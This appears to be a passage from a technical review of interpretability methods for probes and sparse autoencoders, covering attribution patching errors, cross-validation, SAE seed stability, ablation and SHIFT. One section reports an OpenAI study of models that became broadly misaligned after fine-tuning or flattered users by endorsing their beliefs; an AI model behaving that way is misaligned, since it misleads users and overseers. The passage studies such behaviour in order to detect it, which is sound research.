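In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the squared term in the expansion directly and found that most of the error comes from non-linear computation later in the network. The curvature at the patched component was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network, and using the component's curvature as a correction made the estimates worse. Their correction adds the squared term for the whole network, either once or in several smaller steps along the path. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model chooses between two names, and in the fact task it completes a factual statement.

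| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected once | Corrected in five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Too costly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Too costly |

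The correction works well for names in most models, but hardly at all for facts. Averaging the gradient over enough points should give the true effect, so an error of 41% with ten points suggests that the output changes abruptly along the path or that something besides curvature is involved. The experiments mostly covered attention heads and neurons, so the error rates for SAE features may differ.

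Dividing the size of the squared term by the size of the first-order estimate gives a warning score that requires no exact patching. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had estimates that far off. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, and its score of 1.32 correctly marked the estimate as unreliable.

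How well attribution patching works also depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports no significant correlation between attribution patching's estimates and the results of exact patching in π0.5, a model that controls robots. Attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for one type of change to the input, but the true effect of that change was negative.

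### Features near the selection cutoff

SAEs can introduce additional error when we trace how a feature at one layer affects features at the next. An **attribution graph** records these effects as gradients. But a TopK SAE keeps only the k features with the highest encoder scores and sets the rest to zero, so a small change in the scores can replace one feature with another, which the gradients can miss.

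Suppose k = 2 and the three highest scores are 5, 3 and 2.95. Removing a feature at the earlier layer lowers the second score by 0.1. The graph predicts that the second feature falls from 3 to 2.9 and that the third stays at zero. In fact, the second feature falls to zero and the third rises to 2.95.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs on small Pythia models and found that setting one feature to zero changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. The features that entered or left the selection accounted for most of the change in feature values. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every encoder score and then selects the top k again. In one pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no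 change scores 1. The usual graph's error was only 0.075 in a pair of SAEs without a top-k rule, so most of its error comes from the cutoff.

More accurate feature values did not lead to better predictions of the model's output. Li inserted the predicted values into Pythia-70M and measured its preference for the correct verb form. The average error in this preference was 0.285 logits for the margin graph, 0.146 for the usual graph, and 0.237 for predicting no change. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction changes more than the activation does, and an opposite change in the reconstruction error offsets the excess. The inserted values left out this offset. Li tested only one task and one pair of SAEs. Li also found that running the model again was faster than computing the margin graph for the 48 interventions timed at each position, so the graph does not always save time.

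### OpenAI's latent-attribution study

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, December 2025) used first-order attribution to find features behind unwanted behaviour in two models. One had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not. The researchers sampled good and bad completions of the same prompts, which gave 35 pairs for the first model and 148 for the second.

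For each completion, they computed the gradient g of the log-loss, which is lower when the model considers the completion more likely. The attribution of feature j at one prompt token was

−(g·dⱼ)((a − ā)·dⱼ)

where a is the activation and ā its average over many prompts. The score is positive if the feature's direction made the completion more likely, compared with an average activation. The researchers averaged it over the prompt's tokens, subtracted the good completion's score from the bad one's, and averaged the result over all pairs. They typically work with an SAE of two million features, far too many to remove one by one.

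Both completions in a pair follow the same prompt, so the activations on the prompt's tokens are identical and only the gradients differ. The difference in mean activation between bad and good completions would therefore be zero for every feature. For comparison, the researchers instead ranked features by how much their activations differed between the misaligned model and an aligned model.

They took the top 100 features from each ranking and steered with each feature separately, away from the behaviour in the misaligned model and towards it in the aligned one. GPT-5 graded the results. In both case studies, the attribution ranking contained more features that changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger.

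The same feature ranked first by attribution in both studies and was the strongest for steering towards either behaviour, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. It fires on heated political argument, and steering with it makes the model provocative and aggressive. Both increases may therefore come from an extreme tone that GPT-5 grades as bad in either setting, rather than from anything specific to misalignment or flattery.

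The result supports using attribution to shortlist features for steering, but it does not show that attribution beats a difference of means between labelled examples, because the activation ranking compared two models. Steering also tests whether a feature could change the behaviour, while attribution estimates whether it contributed to a particular completion. The formula also simplifies by using the activation's projection onto the decoder direction in place of the feature's value, so a feature that is not firing can get a score if other features push the activation in a similar direction. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that the first-order estimate is poor where the output has levelled off, and recommend using completions the model itself produced.

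### From single decisions to a ranking

To rank features overall, we have to combine their attributions across many decisions. The following invented numbers cover 100 decisions:

| Feature | Contributions | Signed mean | Mean absolute value | Share of cases above 1 in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review length | +2 in 50 cases, −2 in 50 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| Complaint about food | +0.5 in every case | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
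| Threat of legal action | +20 in one case, otherwise 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1% |

Length ranks last by signed mean and first by mean absolute value. The threat of legal action ranks low on both, although it decides the one case in which it appears. Ranking features by their largest single contribution would put it first, and may suit a monitor for rare events better. *φ-Table* (2025) criticises the common practice of reporting only a ranking by magnitude, because such a ranking omits each effect's direction, uncertainty and stability.

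For a linear probe with the dataset average as the baseline, each feature's signed contributions average to zero over the whole dataset because the deviations from the average cancel. If we use the average satisfied review as the baseline and average the contributions over dissatisfied reviews, we get the feature's weight times the difference between its class means (dissatisfied minus satisfied).

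*CIMLA* (2023) uses the root mean square of the attributions. For a linear model with independent features, this equals the absolute value of the standardised weight, so a suppressor can rank high. Averaging a linear probe's attributions over a dataset therefore mostly reproduces scores we already have. The individual attributions also show how much each feature contributes to a single decision and how that contribution varies across decisions.

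The signed mean is more useful if we attribute the probability of the correct label. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) shows that a feature's average Shapley value is then its share of the model's accuracy beyond what the model would achieve without any features. Accuracy here means how often a label drawn at random from the model's predicted probabilities is correct.

A feature's contributions can also cancel within a single decision. When texts have no common template, Marks and colleagues sum a feature's effects over all tokens of a text, so a feature that pushes towards an apology at one token and away from it at another may have a total near zero. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each component's effect before averaging over prompts, so that opposite effects on different prompts don't cancel.

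Even a single attribution can combine effects that cancel out. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) illustrates this with the function x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, in which each feature has an effect of its own and an effect that depends on the other. If the features are independent and average zero, the Shapley value of x₁ is x₁ + x₁x₂. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, setting x₁ to zero would change the output from −2 to −1, but the two terms cancel and the attribution is zero, which taking its absolute value does not change.

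In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct a more extreme case, a function that depends on a feature whose marginal Shapley value is zero at every point in the data. This can happen because the calculation also evaluates the function on combinations of feature values that never occur, and the function's outputs there can hide the dependence. They recommend shuffling each column of the feature table separately before computing the Shapley values. If a feature's mean absolute Shapley value is still close to zero, the feature can safely be dropped. A linear probe does not have this problem, because a feature that varies in the data and has a non-zero weight always gets some non-zero contributions.

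Averaging over more prompts reduces random noise in attribution patching, but not errors that are consistently in the same direction. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's errors tend to recur across prompts for the same task. They measured the exact effects on a few prompts, calculated each component's average error, and added it to the estimates for new prompts. On a task of completing factual statements, this cut the error of the average effects by 75% to 79%. Averaging the few exact measurements alone was 6 to 15 times less accurate, because a component's effect varies more from prompt to prompt than the error of its estimate does.

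## Repeating the scores across folds, splits and seeds

An attribution averaged over thousands of decisions still comes from one probe fitted to one sample of examples, and another sample could rank the features differently. To measure how much the ranking changes, we can refit the probe on different parts of the data and score every feature each time. We can also retrain the SAE, which changes the dictionary of features.

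### Scoring features fold by fold

For a linear probe, per-fold attribution has six steps:

1. Sort the examples into groups with a common source, such as an author, a text template or a restaurant. Assign whole groups to five folds, with similar class proportions in each.
2. Set one fold aside. Use only the other four to preselect features, compute scaling factors and choose the penalty strength. Choosing the penalty requires further splits within these four folds, and those splits should keep groups together too.
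3. Refit the probe on all four folds with the chosen settings.
4. On the held-out fold, multiply each feature's weight by its difference of means. This gives the feature's average contribution in positive examples minus its average contribution in negative ones, so the baseline cancels.
5. Record each feature's weight, sign, rank and held-out contribution, and whether the probe selected it, meaning that its weight is not zero.
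6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each of the other folds. A feature's **selection frequency** is the share of the five probes that selected it.

A suppressor's held-out contribution is close to zero, so an auditor who wants to find every feature the probe relies on should also record each feature's mean absolute contribution.

The following table uses invented numbers for an L1-penalised probe on restaurant reviews. It compares a feature for complaints about food with one for visit dates.

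| Held-out fold | Food: weight | Food: rank | Food: contribution | Date: weight | Date: rank | Date: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.3 | 9 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.88 | 0 | None | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.90 | −0.2 | 14 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.90 | 0 | None | 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.5 | 4 | −0.20 |

The food feature has a selection frequency of 100%, a constant sign and a steady contribution. The date feature has a selection frequency of 60%, and its sign changes. In fold 5 it has its largest weight but a negative contribution, because the probe learned from the training reviews to associate dates with dissatisfaction, while in the held-out reviews satisfied guests mentioned dates more often. You cannot see this from the weights alone, or from the earlier comparison of probe variants, which kept the data fixed and changed only the fitting choices.

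### Keeping related examples together

Suppose one restaurant serves terrible food, so almost all its reviews express dissatisfaction. A random split puts some of these reviews in the training part and others in the held-out fold. A probe can then score well by using the restaurant's name, and the name feature gets a large held-out contribution. A split grouped by restaurant keeps all these reviews together. If they are in the held-out fold, the name feature never fires in training and gets no weight.

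*MAPS* describes the same problem for a probe that predicts whether a small change to a protein causes disease. Harmful changes are far more common in some genes than in others, so under a random split a probe can score well just by recognising the gene. *MAPS* therefore keeps each cluster of similar proteins on one side of the split.

Related examples also make results look more precise than they are. The MAPS test set has 12,565 protein variants but only 494 clusters. In a follow-up analysis in *MAPS scores held-out missense at 0.9482 AUROC*, ching-goodfire computed 95% intervals by resampling the test data. The intervals were 0.0077 wide on average when resampling single variants and 0.0167 when resampling whole clusters.

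Validation data need grouping as well. As the MAPS training set grew, validation AUROC rose from 0.945 to 0.965, while test AUROC stayed between 0.944 and 0.946. The validation examples came from the same clusters as the training examples, so extra data on those protein families raised the validation score without improving performance on the unfamiliar families in the test set. A penalty strength chosen on such validation data could favour features that identify a family.

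The right grouping depends on what will be new when we use the probe. If we will apply the probe to new restaurants, we should group by restaurant. If we will apply it to new reviews of the same restaurants, grouping by author may be enough.

### Choosing features on the test labels

Step 2 repeats the preselection in every fold because choosing features using all the labels would let the held-out examples influence the choice. Suppose a table contains 300 examples with 12,288 independent features of Gaussian noise, and half the examples get a positive label at random. No probe can do better than an AUROC of 0.5 on new data.

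If a researcher ranks the features by difference of means on all 300 examples, the top 20 will each differ between the classes by about 0.4 standard deviations by chance. Splitting the data into folds afterwards does not remove these chance differences, because the held-out examples were used in the ranking. A probe that adds up these 20 features, each with the sign of its difference, reaches a held-out AUROC of about 0.89. If the researcher instead selects the features again in each fold, using only the training data, the expected AUROC falls to 0.5.

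Single-feature scores have the same bias. In this noise table, the highest AUROC of any feature would be about 0.63. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does not correct the inflated scores of the features that pass. To get an unbiased estimate, we have to choose the feature on one part of the data and score it on another.

### Why the spread between folds misleads

Researchers often report a cross-validated AUROC as an average ± the standard deviation across folds. With five folds, dividing that standard deviation by √5 gives a valid standard error only if the five results are independent. They aren't, because the training sets overlap. With 300 examples, each training set contains 240, and any two share 180 (75%), so a quirk in the shared examples affects both probes.

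Suppose each of K fold scores has variance v, and each pair of scores has covariance c. The variance of their average is

v/K + (K − 1)c/K

The usual formula estimates (v − c)/K instead, because it uses only the differences between folds, and an error that shifts all the folds equally does not change those differences. If K = 5 and the correlation between scores is 0.5, the true variance is 0.6v but the formula gives 0.1v, so the standard error is too small by a factor of about 2.4.

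Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) prove in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every data distribution, so we can't simply estimate the covariance and correct for it.

The error can be large in tables with many features. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated 90 examples with 1,000 features, only four of which affected the label, and fitted L1-penalised logistic regressions. Their 90% intervals for the prediction error missed the true value 31% of the time instead of 10%. To miss it only 10% of the time, the intervals would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide.

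Bates and colleagues propose a form of nested cross-validation as a remedy. It sets one fold aside, runs a complete cross-validation on the rest, and compares that estimate with the error on the fold set aside. Repeating this many times shows how far cross-validation estimates tend to be from the true error. *Confidence intervals for the Cox model test error from cross-validation* (2022) reports similar results for a model of survival times, and finds that the method needs many repetitions when features outnumber examples, as they usually do in SAE feature tables. The method works for errors averaged over examples, so it needs adapting for the AUROC, which is computed from pairs of examples.

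For ordinary linear regression, Bates and colleagues also prove that cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to many samples better than it estimates the error of the model fitted to the available data. Per-fold feature scores have a similar limitation. They describe which features the fitting procedure tends to use, but the deployed probe, usually refitted on all the data, may weight those features differently.

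### Repeated splits, stability selection and stability indices

With five folds, a selection frequency can take only six values. If we assign the groups to folds 50 times, we get 250 probes and finer frequencies, and the result depends less on any one assignment. But repetition adds no data, so even the average over a million repetitions would contain the sampling error of the original 300 examples. Dividing the spread by √250 would therefore be even more misleading than dividing it by √5. When we use repeated splits, we also assume that the groups are independent of each other and resemble the groups the probe will be applied to later.

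**Stability selection**, which Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann proposed in 2010, turns selection frequencies into a limit on false selections. We draw a random half of the data, fit an L1-penalised probe, note which features it selects, and repeat this about 100 times. We then keep the features whose selection frequency is at least some threshold τ. If each probe selects q of p features on average, the expected number of irrelevant features among those we keep is at most

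q² / ((2τ − 1)p)

With q = 50, p = 12,288 and τ = 0.75, the limit is about 0.4 features.

The proof assumes independent examples, so with grouped data we should draw half of the groups. It also assumes that all irrelevant features are equally likely to be selected, which is doubtful for SAE features because their firing rates and scales differ so much. A suppressor counts as relevant here because the best linear probe uses it, so stable selection is not evidence that a feature carries information about the label. If L1 selects one of two nearly identical features in half of the fits and the other in the rest, both fall below the threshold of 0.75, even though every probe used one of them.

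A **stability index** summarises how well whole sets of selected features agree. If two probes each select k of p features and have r in common, Ludmila Kuncheva's index is

(r − k²/p) / (k − k²/p)

Here k²/p is the overlap expected by chance. Two sets of 50 features that share 25 score 0.50 if there are 12,288 features in total, but 0 if there are only 100. Later indices allow sets of different sizes. These indices usually treat features as unrelated, so replacing a complaint feature with its near-copy counts as a complete disagreement. Grouping similar features before computing the index or the selection frequencies avoids this.

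### A protein-screening example

In *VFUSE*, which lists per-fold attribution as a future improvement, Yu and Olson (2026) fitted L2-penalised probes to a protein-design model's activations to detect hazardous proteins. Their main dataset has 275 examples, or about 55 per fold, and each SAE has 12,288 features. They ran five-fold cross-validation twice, once with random folds and once with related proteins kept in the same fold. The table gives the mean AUROC ± standard deviation across folds for two of the model's layers, which they call blocks.

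| Probe input | Random folds | Grouped folds |
|---|---|---|
| Block 6, raw activations | 0.722 ± 0.073 | 0.592 ± 0.027 |
| Block 6, SAE features | 0.717 ± 0.089 | 0.599 ± 0.106 |
| Block 12, raw activations | 0.863 ± 0.063 | 0.763 ± 0.136 |
| Block 12, SAE features | 0.877 ± 0.025 | 0.817 ± 0.102 |

Much of the block 6 probes' apparent success came from recognising protein families. The feature probe's score fell by 0.118 on unfamiliar families, to only 0.099 above guessing. At block 12 it fell by 0.060. The paper's text gives larger drops of 0.22 and 0.13, which do not match its table.

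Yu and Olson write that at certain blocks probes detect hazardous designs "significantly better" from SAE features than from raw activations. The largest advantage is 0.054, at block 12 with grouped folds. If both probes used the same folds, the right test compares their scores fold by fold, using the standard deviation of the five differences. The table doesn't include that standard deviation, but it must be at least the gap between the two probes' own standard deviations, 0.136 − 0.102 = 0.034, which it would equal if their scores were perfectly correlated.

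In this best case, an ordinary paired t-test gives t = 3.6, above the 5% threshold of 2.8. If the correlation between the two probes' fold scores is below 0.97, the result is not significant. The test doesn't account for the overlap between training sets. A common correction by Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio increases the variance by a factor of 2.25 for five folds, which lowers t to at most 2.4, so the difference is not significant at any correlation.

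It is also the largest of 14 differences in the full table, which includes other blocks, a second model and a second dataset. SAE features did better than raw activations in seven and worse in seven. The results are consistent with features doing about as well as them, which would still be useful because features are easier to inspect.

Yu and Olson scored single features on all the labelled data, with none held out. At block 12, about 340 features passed the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, and the best had an AUROC of 0.819 (the abstract gives 0.84). Selection alone can't explain such a high score, because the best of 12,288 noise features would reach only about 0.64 with 275 independent examples in two equal classes.

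Family resemblance could explain more of it, because the rank test treats related proteins as independent. In the extreme case where the proteins come from only 50 families of near-copies, half of them hazardous, the best noise feature would reach about 0.8. The dataset is probably more varied than that, but the reported significance of about 10⁻¹³ is overstated if many of the proteins are related. Ranking the features on four grouped folds and scoring the best ones on the fifth would address both problems.

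### Retraining the SAE

All these checks keep the SAE fixed, but SAE training starts from random weights, so a different seed can produce a different dictionary. To compare two dictionaries, researchers usually pair each feature in one with a feature in the other to maximize the total cosine similarity between paired directions.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) counts a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of a single feature in another SAE. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trains 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and uses only the decoder direction to measure how often each feature recurs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varies the amount of training data instead of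 the seed and compares each SAE with one trained on 500 million tokens.

| Source and language model | What changed | Features that recur |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | Seed | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | Seed | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | Seed | 75% on average |
| Ghosh and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B, ReLU SAE | 5 million tokens | 28% |
| Ghosh and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B, ReLU SAE | 50 million tokens | 47% |
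| Ghosh and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK SAE | 5 million tokens | 2% |
| Ghosh and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK SAE | 50 million tokens | 29% |

The figures are not directly comparable because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, and less in TopK SAEs than in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, but longer training increased the overlap. Standard quality measures do not detect low overlap. In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, SAEs trained on 25 to 50 million tokens already reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference SAE, although most of their features did not recur in it.

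Even a feature with a convincing description may not appear in another SAE. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features appeared in only one, and many of these had descriptions that predicted their activations well.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that most features recur either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The unstable ones fire less often and tend to respond to punctuation or word fragments. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or to the language model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. But these measurements are averages over ordinary text, so a rare unstable feature could still matter to a probe for rare events.

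The unstable features also span similar subspaces in different SAEs, so an SAE can lack a feature and still capture its information. In four dimensions, for example, we can replace four perpendicular directions with four others that each have a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every original direction. Both sets span the same space, but no new feature would count as a match for an old one. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports an average cosine of only about 0.35 between matched features in networks that solve physics equations, and likewise interprets the dictionaries as different but equally valid decompositions.

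Even matched features can get different scores. Two decoder directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart. If one is at 45 degrees to the weight vector of a raw-activation probe, the other, from a different SAE, could be almost perpendicular to that vector and have an induced weight close to zero. Comparing rankings from different SAEs therefore requires comparing the scores as well as counting the matched features.

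Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features from different sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have the same effect on the underlying model. The experiments used two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in three settings that differed in model, layer or dictionary size. Li trained five SAEs per setting, removed a feature from the model's activations, and separately removed the matching feature found by another SAE. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes in the model's output was at most half the size of the first change.

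Between 12% and 70% of the 2,560 pairs in each setting passed. None passed when Li matched features to an SAE with random decoder directions, so the successes were not due to chance. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs failed even though their encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7. Only 8% to 58% of the sampled features passed with their matches in all four other SAEs.

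Feature splitting does not seem to explain most of the failures. When Li replaced the single match with a weighted combination of all features in the other SAE, the number of passing pairs rose only slightly, for example from 304 to 345. Too little training data might explain some of the failures. Each SAE was trained on about a million image tokens or fewer, and Ghosh and colleagues found that features recur much more often with more data, though they studied language models.

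Li also gives a cheaper check that compares what the two features add to the activations, without running the rest of the model. Its error score is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' values across tokens, and r is the size of the second feature's values relative to the first's. With c = 0.9, ρ = 0.8 and r = 1, the score is 0.56, well above the limit of 0.25, even though the directions are close. This check wrongly predicted the outcome of the full test for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Li recommends using it to screen matches and keeping the full test for edits whose final effect matters.

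## Removing features to test the scores

A feature can score highly in every fold and still make no difference to a decision. Ablation tests for an effect directly, by removing the feature and measuring how the output changes. The meaning of the result depends on where researchers remove the feature, what value replaces it, how many features they remove at once, and whether they refit the classifier afterwards.

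### What each kind of removal tests

For a linear probe on SAE features, replacing a feature's value zⱼ with a constant rⱼ lowers the logit by wⱼ(zⱼ − rⱼ). This is the feature's attribution with rⱼ as the baseline, so ablation is redundant for a single logit. Ablation is still useful for measuring the change in the probe's accuracy, which depends on how many examples cross the threshold.

Setting a removed feature to zero instead of its average shifts every logit by the same amount. The order of the examples does not change, so the AUROC is the same, but accuracy at a fixed threshold can differ. If the food-complaint feature has a weight of 0.8 and an average of 1, setting it to zero gives logits 0.8 lower than setting it to its average. Some reviews may fall below the threshold only because of this shift.

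To test the underlying model, we edit the activation and let the later layers recompute:

x′ = x − (zⱼ − rⱼ)dⱼ

The later layers are non-linear, so the replacement value can change the result less predictably. Marks and colleagues replaced a feature's value with its average at the same token position for sentences that share a template, and with zero for biographies, which don't share one. A third option is the median, which is zero for any feature that fires on fewer than half the inputs.

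| What the researcher does | What a drop in performance shows |
|---|---|
| Removes the feature from the probe's input and keeps the weights | This probe relies on the feature |
| Removes the feature from the probe's input and refits the probe | The other features cannot fully replace it |
| Removes the feature from the model's activation and measures the model's own output | The model uses the feature |
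| Removes the feature from the model's activation and refits a classifier on a later layer | The later layer does not get the same help by another route |

Refitting tests whether the information is available elsewhere, not what the original classifier relied on. A drop after refitting doesn't prove that the feature carries label information, because removing a suppressor such as review length also makes the new probe worse.

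The average effect also depends on which inputs we include. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025) distinguishes the effect over all inputs from the effect over inputs where the feature fires. If a feature fires on 2% of reviews and removing it flips 30% of those decisions, the overall flip rate is 0.6%. The 30% measures the feature's importance when it is present, while the 0.6% measures its importance for the whole dataset.

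### Controls

The formula above keeps the SAE's reconstruction error. Inserting an edited reconstruction would delete that error, which can do more damage than the edit itself. When Marks and colleagues tested how models choose verb forms, deleting the SAE errors in the residual stream (the vector that each layer reads and adds to) severely disrupted the models. A study that uses reconstructions should therefore compare the edited reconstruction with an unedited one.

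Removing a feature should also be compared with removing random features that fire about as often and as strongly. Decoder directions usually have length one, so setting feature j to zero moves the activation by a distance of zⱼ. Matching the feature values therefore also matches the size of the edit. Without matching, a random feature will usually be zero already, so removing it does nothing, and removing almost any active feature looks important by comparison.

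As with the other scores, researchers should choose features on one set of examples and measure the effect of removing them on another. They should also check that the output remains well formed. Suppose an ablation cuts the share of replies that open with an apology from 80% to 40%, but the share that open with thanks rises only from 20% to 25%. The other 35% now open with neither, so the edit has at least partly broken the model instead of changing its choice.

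Before interpreting a zero effect, we should check that the feature fires on the test examples. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied a small artificial model whose true concepts were known. A well-trained SAE had a feature with a closely matching decoder direction for each of 22 concepts, but for two of them the feature never fired when the concept was present. In a poorly trained SAE, this happened for 17 of the 22. This can happen when the model stores two concepts as opposite directions along one line. The feature's value can't be negative, so it fires for only one of them. Ablating the feature doesn't affect the other concept, but steering along the same line does.

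### Redundant features

An ablation can also have no effect because another feature carries the same information. Suppose two duplicate features equal 1 on every dissatisfied review and 0 on every satisfied one, and the classes are the same size. The table shows what happens when we remove one or both by setting them to zero.

| Classifier and measure | Neither removed | First removed | Second removed | Both removed |
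|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with weights 4 and 4 and constant −2, logit on dissatisfied reviews | 6 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| The same probe, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Probe with weights 8 and 0 and constant −2, accuracy | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Either probe after refitting, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Model output min(1, z₁ + z₂) on dissatisfied reviews | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

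Removing either duplicate from the first probe does not change its accuracy, but removing both reduces it to chance. The logit shows that the probe relies on each of them, which is a reason to report logits as well as decisions. In the last row, even the model's continuous output does not show the dependence. The gradient is also zero, so first-order attribution would leave both features off the shortlist. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline would give each of them 0.5.

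To find such cases, we have to remove several features at once. A dictionary of 12,288 features contains about 75 million pairs, too many to try. We can instead remove groups of similar features, like those used to compare probe variants, or remove the top k features in a ranking and gradually increase k.

The reverse test keeps a chosen set of features and ablates everything else. Keeping only the first duplicate leaves the output unchanged in every row except the first, where the logit falls from 6 to 2 but the decision stays the same. So the first duplicate is sufficient for the decision, although removing only that feature makes it seem unimportant.

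Marks and colleagues ran both tests on verb agreement, using sentences they had not used to select the features. With everything else set to its average, about 100 features and error terms preserved most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 preserved most of Gemma-2-2B's. Preserving half the performance took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. This comparison favours the features, because each error term counts as one component but is a whole vector. In the opposite test, removing a few of the selected components eliminated the models' performance, even when they kept all the error terms. The researchers left the earliest third of the selected network out of these tests, because components there respond to specific words, which differed between the two sets of sentences.

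### SHIFT

The best-known use of ablation to correct a classifier is SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues introduced for cases where the training data cannot separate the intended signal from an unwanted one. They trained a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M or Gemma-2-2B to classify short professional biographies, as in Marks's example above. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender and profession predicted the label equally well.

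The method has four steps:

1. Estimate each SAE feature's effect on the classifier's loss, using integrated gradients with a zero baseline, and keep those with the largest effects.
2. Inspect the texts that activate each feature and the words it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero inside the language model.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear layer on the same biased data, using activations from the edited model.

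The researchers judged that 55 of the 67 features they kept for Pythia were irrelevant, as were 43 of the 46 they kept for Gemma. Many of the irrelevant features responded to gender, for example by promoting words associated with women.

They then tested the classifiers on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. In the table, gender accuracy measures how well the classifier's output predicts gender, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is whichever of the four has the lowest profession accuracy.

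| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 67.7% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 67.3% | 87.5% | 82.3% | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 51.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 95.0% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
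| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 90.2% | 60.1% | 50.1% | 67.7% | 86.7% |
| Features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 80.8% | 54.3% | 53.7% | 62.9% | 56.7% |
| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 65.1% | 73.2% | 84.3% | 41.5% | 5.6% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

The original classifiers mostly detected gender. Removing the features almost eliminated their dependence on gender, and retraining raised profession accuracy to that of a classifier trained on balanced data. The concept bottleneck, which classifies texts by their similarity to a list of concept vectors, worked well, but less well than SHIFT with retraining. Choosing features by human judgement worked about as well as choosing the same number using balanced labels. Using neurons instead of features worked less well because the neurons that contributed most to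 predicting gender were also useful for predicting profession.

The random control is weaker than it looks because it matched the number of features but not how often or how strongly they fire, so most of the random features may have been inactive. The fall in gender accuracy is better evidence that the chosen features carried the unwanted cue, because general damage to the classifier would have lowered profession accuracy as well.

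The retrained classifiers also do not prove that all gender information is gone. Profession alone is enough to classify the biased training data, so the new linear layer can fit that data without using any gender information that remains. Training a separate probe to predict gender from the edited activations would test this. SHIFT can also only remove what the SAE has captured, and the researchers acknowledge that different people may judge the same features differently.

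### Benchmark scores based on SHIFT

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, turns the idea behind SHIFT into two automatic scores. Both involve setting features to zero rather than steering with them, because steering with a few features can change an output even if many others represent the same concept. Zeroing removes the concept completely only if the researcher has found all of its features.

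**Spurious correlation removal** (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as the biographies above. It removes the k features with the highest attribution to a second probe that predicts the unwanted label, then tests the biased probe on balanced data without retraining it. The score is the fraction of the accuracy gap between the biased probe and an unbiased one that the removal closes. If the biased probe has 62% accuracy, an unbiased one has 93%, and removal raises the biased probe's accuracy to 80%, the score is 18/31, or 0.58.

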